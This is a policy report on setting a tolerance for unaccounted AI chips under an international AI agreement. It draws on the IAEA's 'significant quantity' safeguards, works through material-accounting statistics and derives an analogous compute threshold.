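# How much AI compute could go unaccounted for before an international agreement fails

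## Why an agreement on AI needs a figure for missing chips

Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would limit the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or at least declare it to one another. Many of these proposals rely on counting computer chips. Each country would declare the specialised chips on its territory, and inspectors would compare the declaration with what they find. A shortfall would raise the suspicion that someone is using the missing chips in secret. A count in the millions will never match the records exactly, so the parties have to decide how large a shortfall they can accept without defeating the agreement's purpose. There is no agreed figure, and published proposals imply anything from 16 chips to hundreds of thousands.

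### Why count chips at all

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone can copy a dataset, a program or a trained model and send the copy abroad, so an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell how many others exist. A chip can be in only one place at a time, its owner can keep others from using it, and its speed is easy to measure. Large collections of chips also need large buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide.

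The most advanced chips also depend on very few suppliers. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of a research group that considers a global pause on training feasible, gives the example of the machines that print these chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines, and it depends on a single German company for their mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A state that wanted a secret source of new chips would have to reproduce much of this supply chain.

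*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" use of compute as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and limits its verification methods to activity of that size. The Mint article gives a much higher figure, hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, for training models well beyond the current frontier, such as OpenAI's Astra. It also acknowledges that nobody may ever detect a person who trains a small model on a single computer. Neither figure is a measurement of how much compute a violation takes. They differ mostly because they refer to different activities, and every attempt to set a figure faces the same difficulty.

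The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of powerful AI, advises counting chips rather than data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 paper on verification explains that many data centres never train AI and that states can secure the supply of chips more easily. Watching only the largest sites would also encourage a cheat to spread the work over many small ones. Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips by hand almost at once with existing technology, so long as governments let them in. American and Soviet inspectors did roughly the same with missiles.

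Even an exact count of chips would leave some risks uncovered. Sastry and colleagues warn of specialised models that need little compute and could still be dangerous, for example in military use. Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors prove a training run stayed below a set number of operations, that threshold might be the wrong one.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers and adding up the results takes about 2,000 FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s). A machine that finished the calculation above in one second would run at about 2,000 FLOP/s.

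Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to show how much compute there is, so compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) when each number is stored in 16 bits. Four chips that are each half as fast count as 2 H100e.

Chips run below their peak speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The speed a chip sustains in practice is its usable speed. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and if it sustains half of its 8-bit peak (50 per cent utilisation), it performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. At this usable speed, 1 H100e performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and 1,000 H100e perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

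Owners use the chips for training, post-training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that largely make it up, by passing large amounts of data through the model. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance to make a general language model better at writing software. Inference is running a trained model, which happens each time a chatbot produces an answer. MIRI points out that most chips that can run AI can also train it, so an inspectorate cannot ignore a missing chip just because its owner bought it to serve a chatbot.

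### Why the count never balances

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the second check, inspectors must account for everything that happens in known data centres and satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Unaccounted compute falls under this last requirement. It consists of chips outside any declared and monitored place, whether someone has hidden them, lost them or never recorded them.

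Most reasons why chips go missing from a ledger are mundane. Chips fail, and technicians scrap them without recording it. Companies sell old servers through brokers or go bankrupt, and the buyers keep poorer records. Chips made before the agreement may lack records because nobody expected an inspector to ask about them.

Other chips go missing because they were smuggled. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes a case in which American authorities accused a Singaporean firm of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China. The final owner of such chips has good reason not to declare them, even if he uses them only for something harmless, such as recommending videos. From the outside, they look the same as chips in a covert project, meaning AI development that a state or firm conducts secretly in breach of the agreement.

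An inspectorate needs a tolerance, which is the amount of compute that can be missing or unexplained before inspectors treat it as a possible violation. Nuclear inspectors use a comparable number, the "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

Engineering can inform how many missing chips an agreement should tolerate, but it cannot settle the number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each number expressed how much remaining doubt a government would accept, rather than a seismological finding. The treaty the two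 countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking. Other disagreements contributed, so the gap between three and seven does not fully explain the omission.

### The price of a wrong tolerance

A hypothetical example shows how the two possible errors trade off. Twenty honest countries each hold 2 million chips of 1 H100e each, and inspectors count them four times a year. Innocent mistakes cause an error in each count that is independent of the others and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips, or 0.25% of a country's total. Another country of the same size, with equally imperfect records, hides 10,000 chips.

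| Tolerance | False alarms a year among the 20 honest countries | Chance that one count exposes the 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | about 13 | 84% |
| 10,000 chips | about 2 | 50% |
| 15,000 chips | about 1 in nine years | 16% |

At the tightest tolerance, the inspectorate would probably catch the cheat, but it would also accuse an honest country about once a month. At the loosest, it would hardly ever make a false accusation, but it would miss the cheat five times out of six. Changing the tolerance reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas more accurate counting reduces both. If innocent mistakes came to 1,000 chips instead of 5,000, a tolerance of 5,000 would expose almost every diversion of this size and cause practically no false alarms. Real errors would be a bigger problem than the ones assumed here, because a server missing from the records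 in March is usually still missing in June, so repeating the count does little to correct the mistake.

False alarms can harm honest countries and weaken the agreement. An accused country can clear itself only by opening more sites and records, but access that reassures a rival can also show the rival where to strike. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this is why arms control is so rare. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An honest government that refuses access to protect military secrets in its data centres could therefore look guilty. Each false alarm would also give domestic opponents of the agreement a new argument against it, and after a dozen false alarms, governments would be slow to act on a real one.

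The harm from tolerating too many missing chips depends on what those chips can do. In three months, 10,000 H100e at usable speed perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors can safely miss that many chips if the agreement forbids only training runs a hundred times that size. But if it forbids something that takes a tenth as much compute, the hidden chips could do it several times between counts, and the states that complied would have given up their projects for nothing.

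### Where negotiations stand

No agreement in force contains a figure for missing chips. The closest thing to a forum for discussing one is the AI dialogue between the United States and China, which has so far dealt with other matters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

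The Los Angeles Times reported that the November agenda consisted of safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) noted that the line was not yet working on the eve of the summit ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent added that both presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes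 that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of the agendas that these outlets describe includes chip accounting, though chips did come up around the summit as a grievance. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Beijing seems unlikely to volunteer an inventory in these conditions, since a full one would show how many restricted chips had reached China despite American rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable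 future".

Governments have made some progress on related problems. In November the United States and nine partners, not including China, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Six American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Its deadlines are the end of 2026 for an external auditor and a month later for minimum standards of internal control, according to an early December report in Romanian by Mediafax, *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Those terms concern how models behave, and an auditor could confirm all of them without knowing where any chips are. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verification methods published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that arrangements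 acceptable to both countries will need further research and testing.

### What a figure has to specify

In the warning agreement that Daley sketches, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach. For missing chips, they would have to specify the number of chips, the activity they fear, and the period over which the chips are missing. The activity matters because a set of chips far too small to train a frontier model from scratch may be more than enough to post-train an existing one. The period matters because the 10,000 H100e in the example perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a week and fifty times as much in a year, so a shortfall that may be harmless if inspectors find the chips soon may be serious if they don't.

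It also matters what area the limit covers. If each site is allowed 2,000 missing chips, ten sites could each be missing 1,000 and pass, even though the country would be missing 10,000. The parties also have to decide how often to revise the limit. MIRI expects that states will need to change what they treat as AI compute as algorithms improve. When a better method halves the FLOP that a given capability requires, the chips already missing can do twice as much, even if no more go missing.

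## How nuclear safeguards define a significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors have used a figure of this kind for about half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not take material from them to make weapons. Its agreements with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty give it the task of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and of deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. To plan its inspections, the agency had to decide how much material was significant, how quickly inspectors had to detect a loss, and how certain they had to be of detecting it.

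### The definition and the values

The current edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction and makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg in uranium below that level. The higher figure presumably allows for the uranium-235 that a state would lose in enriching the material further.

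Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes an account that traces both uranium figures to the first edition of the glossary, published in 1980. The plutonium figure dates from the 1987 edition or earlier, according to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), a critique of the values by Cochran and Paine, two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. They report that an advisory group of experts recommended the values to the IAEA, which cited a 1967 United Nations document as its source for the amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

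The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms is more than the first plutonium bombs contained. The one dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reportedly held 6.1 kg. The figure includes material that a state would unavoidably lose while making the bomb, for instance as scrap from machining. It also assumes that the state has no nuclear weapons and is building its first. The agency acknowledged in a footnote that states with experience could manage with less, but it set them aside as special cases.

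The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is also crude, because it is 25 kg of uranium-235 whatever the level of enrichment. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a nuclear policy blog, compares the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at two levels. At 90 per cent enrichment, it is about 28 kg of uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. At 20 per cent, it is about 400 kg, which contains 80 kg of uranium-235, or more than three significant quantities. Counting significant quantities therefore exaggerates how many bombs a state could make from uranium near the 20 per cent boundary.

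A significant quantity describes the loss of nuclear material that inspectors most need to notice. It is not an allowance that a state may keep to itself, since safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, apart from small holdings that the agency exempts.

### How soon inspectors must notice

A state that has diverted 8 kg of plutonium must still turn it into metal parts for a bomb, and the IAEA hopes to discover the loss before the state can finish a weapon. The glossary estimates how long this conversion would take if the state had already built and tested everything else the weapon needs. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the deadlines the agency set itself for detection.

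| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into metal parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

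The deadlines only roughly match the conversion times. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon's parts in ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be almost three weeks late. The conversion estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, which would give inspectors a little longer. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the agency may extend the deadlines in states where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

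The glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small portions that add up to a significant quantity between one full stocktaking and the next. Interim inspections are meant to catch abrupt diversion, and the full stocktaking, usually annual, is meant to catch protracted diversion. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains that the IAEA in practice cares more about meeting the quantity goal than about meeting the deadline.

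### How sure they must be

No inspection is certain to reveal a diversion, so the agency must also set a minimum probability of detection and an acceptable rate of false alarms. Lyman reports that in the 1970s the same advisory group settled on guidelines of a 90 to 95 per cent detection probability and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. At that rate, an honest plant that accounts for its material once a year would be wrongly suspected about once every twenty years. The current glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of an acceptable rate, which would reduce this to about once a century.

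According to the same glossary, inspectors checking items such as fuel containers commonly choose a sample large enough to have a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of including a faulty item, depending on how much assurance they want. The chance of detection can be lower, because inspectors also have to recognise the faulty item when they measure it.

### Material unaccounted for

To find out whether a plant has lost plutonium, inspectors compare its books with its stock. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

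MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. Its books show that 250 kg should be left at the end of the year, but the operator measures 243 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 7 kg.

At a site that holds only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies or computer chips, MUF should be zero. Any other result means that someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. A plant that processes powders and liquids will almost never get zero, because scales and laboratory tests are slightly off and some plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard error of MUF, which is how far measurement errors alone typically shift the result. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum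 of their squares. With errors of 1 kg in the opening stock, 5 kg in receipts, 4 kg in shipments and 2 kg in the closing stock, it is √(1 + 25 + 16 + 4), or about 6.8 kg.

The inspectors then set an alarm threshold and treat any MUF below it as measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant's MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5 per cent of the time, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 11 kg. The 7 kg in the example would not raise an alarm, and the theft of a full significant quantity, 8 kg, would raise one only about 32 per cent of the time. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would raise the threshold to about 16 kg and lower the chance of detecting that theft to about 13 per cent.

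A theft has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard errors, or about 22 kg at this plant. To detect 8 kg reliably, they would need a standard error of no more than about 2.4 kg.

### Miller's reprocessing plant

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this reasoning to a real design in 1990. Lyman recounts the calculation, which concerned the Rokkasho plant in Japan. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, and Rokkasho's designers meant it to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Miller assumed a measurement error of 1 per cent, the international standard for such plants at the time, and one full stocktaking a year. The IAEA's own formula for the smallest loss it could expect to detect multiplied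 3.29 by the relative error and by the amount of plutonium passing through. Miller's result was 246 kg, which implies a flow of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year:

3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than thirty significant quantities. The standard error alone is about 75 kg, and an alarm threshold with a 5 per cent false alarm rate is about 123 kg, or fifteen significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg in a year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything, so the test could hardly distinguish the two cases.

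Better measurement could in principle solve the problem, but measurement error would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Balancing the material accounts every month would help more quickly, though the operator would have to take a full inventory each time. If errors in measuring the stock were negligible, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 20 kg within a month, which is still two and a half significant quantities. A thief could also stay below each month's detection threshold by spreading the diversion over several months.

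The 2022 glossary still lists 1 per cent as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing, alongside 0.5 per cent for plants that make plutonium fuel and 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment. These values date from the 1970s, and the glossary describes them as achievable in normal operation. Small plants can meet the detection goal much more easily, because the error in kilograms grows with the size of the plant while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At a plant that handles 200 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1 per cent, the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 6.6 kg, which meets the goal.

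The IAEA knew that it could not meet its goal at large plants. According to Lyman, it used a looser standard for them, based on what measurement could achieve. The agency's 1991 inspection criteria no longer included that standard. Lyman writes that some saw its removal as an attempt to tighten the rules, but that it could also be a way of hiding how poorly the method performed.

### What happened when plutonium went missing

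Several plants have reported shortfalls larger than a significant quantity. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment from the time the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the residue without removing it, but only to within about 15 per cent. Even if all 69 kg was still inside the equipment, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until an American pressure group made the dispute public. Cleaning up and replacing equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator said it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

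The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it was estimated to have received. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

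The accounts at the Thorp plant in Britain did expose a real loss, but slowly. A broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed part of the plant. The first warning came from the plant's safeguards department rather than its safety instruments. The department noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff needed another month to confirm the cause. Accountants who need eight months to notice a loss of 190 kg are far from being able to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month.

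Lyman concludes that the agency should accept more false alarms for a better chance of detection. He compares safeguards with airport security, where travellers have tolerated more intrusive checks since 11 September 2001. But a false alarm at an airport delays a traveller by a few minutes, whereas the one at Tokaimura took more than two years to resolve after it became public. A lower alarm threshold would also help little at Rokkasho. Even if inspectors accepted a false alarm every other year, a theft of 8 kg would raise the probability of an alarm only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

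### Is 8 kg too much?

Miller accepted the significant quantity and showed that inspectors could not detect its loss, but Cochran and Paine argue that the figure is too high. In August 1994 they asked the IAEA to reduce it about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They estimate that a highly skilled designer could produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT with 1 kg of plutonium, and that even the 1945 design would produce the same explosion with 3 kg. Such a bomb would be much weaker than the one that destroyed Nagasaki, but Paine said it could still cause severe blast damage across about forty city blocks.

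They cite a series of American tests in 1951, and report that two of them produced explosions of about that size with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium. They argue that by the 1990s many countries could learn from the open literature what only the weapon states knew in 1951. Safeguards also apply to Japan and Germany, which are much more technically capable than the beginner the IAEA had in mind.

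They raise two further objections to how the agency arrived at its figure. They say that adding an allowance for manufacturing losses is imprudent because a bomb-maker can recover much of the scrap. They also say the figure should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state can take material from more than one place.

American agencies already used lower figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules to anyone holding 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy allowed its experts to acknowledge that 4 kg of plutonium was enough for a weapon, and Moore reports that the department still uses 4 kg as its own significant quantity. It is therefore fairly well established that the IAEA's figure is about twice what a competent designer needs, but the case for a factor of eight is weaker. Cochran told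 the New York Times that it came from his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapon experts who would not be named, and the governments that could confirm it keep the details secret.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government on nuclear weapons, also thought the figure was too high but suggested a smaller reduction, to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at the Los Alamos laboratory for two decades, opposed the change. He said that skilled designers could make a bomb with less material, but that it was not clear terrorists could.

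Cochran and Paine illustrate the effect of a lower figure with a plant much like the one at Tokaimura. About 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in its equipment each year, and the operator can measure this residue to within 10 per cent. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, almost a significant quantity. The IAEA has grounds for serious concern only at that point. If a significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years sooner.

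### Why the agency kept the figure

David Kyd, the IAEA's spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. They preferred the higher ones partly because of the cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought this could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses. The nuclear industry also objected to the proposal. An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels said that its hidden purpose was to shut down reprocessing, and that refitting every plant to measure smaller quantities would be too expensive for anyone to do.

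Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gave a more technical defence in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and had found insufficient reason to change them after considering the mass and composition of the material, the availability of weapon technology and the cost of inspections. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, even below 8 kg, and that the chance rises gradually with the amount. At the plant with a standard error of 6.8 kg, for example, a theft of 4 kg would set off the alarm about 15 per cent of the time and a theft of 16 kg about 76 per cent.

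According to Moore, a significant quantity is a planning figure that the agency uses to work out what kind of inspections each plant needs and how often. People often describe it as the approximate or minimum amount needed for a bomb, and he considers both descriptions wrong. Halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspecting plants about twice as often. Since the agency is chronically short of money, any change would become a political dispute among its members.

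These replies explain why the agency has kept the figure, but they do not show that it fits the agency's own definition. If a state can make a bomb from 4 kg of plutonium, nobody can exclude that possibility at 4 kg. Moore concedes that there may be a hole in the system and wants the agency to keep reviewing the risk. A lower figure would not improve detection by itself, because the chance of an alarm at a given plant depends on the measurement error and the threshold, and neither changes when the agency rewrites its table. The benefit would come from the extra inspections and better instruments that the new figure obliged states to pay for. A lower figure might also require new deadlines. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a report from an American policy centre, notes that much smaller significant quantities could considerably change the estimated conversion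 times.

### Seals, cameras and the state as a whole

Besides checking the balance of material, inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents since the last visit. Checking a seal gives a yes-or-no answer, and its accuracy does not depend on how many tonnes pass through the plant. Seals and cameras are therefore especially useful at large plants, where the material balance is most uncertain.

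Cochran and Paine warn that these measures cannot guarantee detection if the plant's own operators plan a diversion carefully. The glossary lists several ways to deceive inspectors, such as tampering with cameras, replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time or, at fuel factories, by arriving at short notice on randomly chosen days.

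A bigger gap became apparent in the 1990s, when the IAEA learned that some states had undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites. Inspectors could have accounted for all the material at every declared plant and still missed these. The agency responded by looking at each state as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

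Under the agency's "state-level approach", analysts work out the plausible routes by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. For example, a state might divert spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and convert it to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors have a chance to catch the state at each step. If they had a 50 per cent chance each time, and the chances were independent, they would have an 87.5 per cent chance of detecting the scheme. Analysts can still use the significant quantity to set targets, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of that amount within a given period.

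The wider view also allows the agency to inspect some declared plants less when it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material anywhere in a state. Lyman thinks it should be careful about this, because its own head of safeguards had conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure the discovery of every hidden activity. A plant that receives fewer checks because the state appears clean may therefore be getting too few.

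It has also become harder for outsiders to judge whether the goals are being met. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), an American think tank, found that the agency's guidelines still required minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, for individual plants and for whole states, but that the agency's annual report on safeguards no longer included the results.

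## What a significant quantity of compute would be

A search of the literature found no definition of a significant quantity of compute. The closest concept is the "compute threshold" in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which is the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be in either FLOP or FLOP/s, but neither is enough to judge a shortfall of chips. If it is in FLOP, the number of missing chips that matters depends on how long they are missing. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 10,000 H100e a little over a day and 100 H100e almost four months. A threshold in FLOP/s can be converted to a number of chips, but it doesn't specify how long they would have to be missing.

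This report uses a new definition, adapted from the IAEA's. A significant quantity of compute is the smallest amount that, if unaccounted for, would leave open the possibility of carrying out a specified prohibited activity within a specified time.

### Turning the definition into a number

The parties must settle the activity, the time available, the area counted and the required confidence before they can get a number from the definition. A hypothetical agreement might ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

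How much computation a cheating state would need depends on which activity the agreement bans. Some activities, such as running many copies of a finished model, have no fixed total. The state would need a certain computing speed for as long as the copies were running, so the significant quantity would depend on that speed and hardly at all on how long the chips had been missing.

The time available is how long a cheat could use the missing chips before inspectors find and stop them. In 100 days, 1 H100e at usable speed performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the significant quantity is:

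10^26 ÷ (8.6 × 10^21) ≈ 11,600 H100e

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on the inspectors' deadline. If inspectors needed 200 days, half as many chips would be enough for the same run. The IAEA can set its quantity and deadline for plutonium separately, because 8 kg is enough for a bomb whether inspectors come every month or every year.

The parties also have to decide the area over which to add up missing chips, such as one building or a whole country. Nuclear experience suggests that the total should include undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such safeguards.

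The same work sketches a system of accounts for AI chips that would detect "many" chips at undeclared locations and "many" declared chips that someone has tampered with. Baker points out that "many" has to mean a lower number for each task than for both together, because the errors that inspectors accept add up. The same applies to the ways of obtaining chips secretly, such as under-reporting a factory's output, removing chips from a data centre or pretending to destroy old ones. If inspectors accepted a shortfall of 5,000 H100e on each of these three routes, 15,000 H100e could go unaccounted for, which is more than the significant quantity in the example.

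The required confidence is how sure the parties want to be that a smaller amount of compute would not be enough. If the agreement sets a limit in FLOP, the main uncertainty is how efficiently a cheating party could run its chips. About 9,600 H100e at 60 per cent utilisation could do as much computation as 11,600 at 50 per cent. The uncertainty is much greater if the parties are worried about a capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that 10^26 FLOP would produce such a model, and a 5 per cent chance that a sixth of that would be enough. A government that accepted even odds would set the significant quantity at 11,600 H100e, and one that wanted to be 95 per cent sure would set it at about 1,900.

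The parties must also decide how likely inspectors should be to notice the loss of a significant quantity. That decision affects how many inspections are needed, but not the size of a significant quantity.

### How chips differ from plutonium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. It argues that critics, who have often included policymakers and researchers, usually compare nuclear and AI governance at the level of whole organisations when they dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable. The idea of a significant quantity should also be examined part by part, because some parts of it suit chips better than plutonium and others suit them much worse.

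Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in bulk. At the Rokkasho plant, a measurement error of 1 per cent could hide more than thirty significant quantities of plutonium a year. Chips are whole items, like sealed fuel assemblies, so counting them involves no such measurement error, however many a country owns. The IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that every AI chip could have a unique identifier for inspectors to check against the declared inventory.

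In Baker's scheme, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from a data centre's list and ask the operator to produce the chips. The operator would have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so it could not excuse a missing chip by saying it had just been shipped elsewhere. If 10,000 of the 2 million chips on a country's list were missing, a random check of 600 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

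The list can still be wrong, and a random check of listed chips cannot reveal a chip that was never on it. Krawec proposes that data centres submit confidential inventories of their chips, memory and networking equipment, modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. The proposal gets a low rating for feasibility because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

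Inspectors must also know the type of chip to convert a count into H100e. Even then the result is crude, much like the IAEA's figure for highly enriched uranium, which ignores the level of enrichment. Two sets of chips with the same speed in H100e can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, and both affect what a developer can train on them.

A bigger difference is that chips can be reused, whereas plutonium that goes into one bomb is no longer available for another. A few chips running for a long time can therefore do the same work as many running for a short time. In the example, 100,000 H100e would complete the forbidden run in 12 days, 10,000 in 116 days and 1,000 in a little over three years. This trade-off has limits, because ten chips would need more than three centuries and a very large number would lose some of their speed waiting for one another.

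A state that hides twice as many chips finishes its training run in half the time, whereas a state that steals twice as much plutonium as it needs does not finish its first bomb much sooner. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a larger theft of chips. They also have fewer chances to catch a state that is willing to wait. A state that diverts plutonium in small portions must remove material repeatedly and could be caught each time. With chips, it can remove about 3,200 H100e once and use them to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

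Seizing the chips halfway through a training run would help inspectors, because the developers would have done only half the work. But developers routinely save partly trained models, so they could copy the latest version to another site and continue there.

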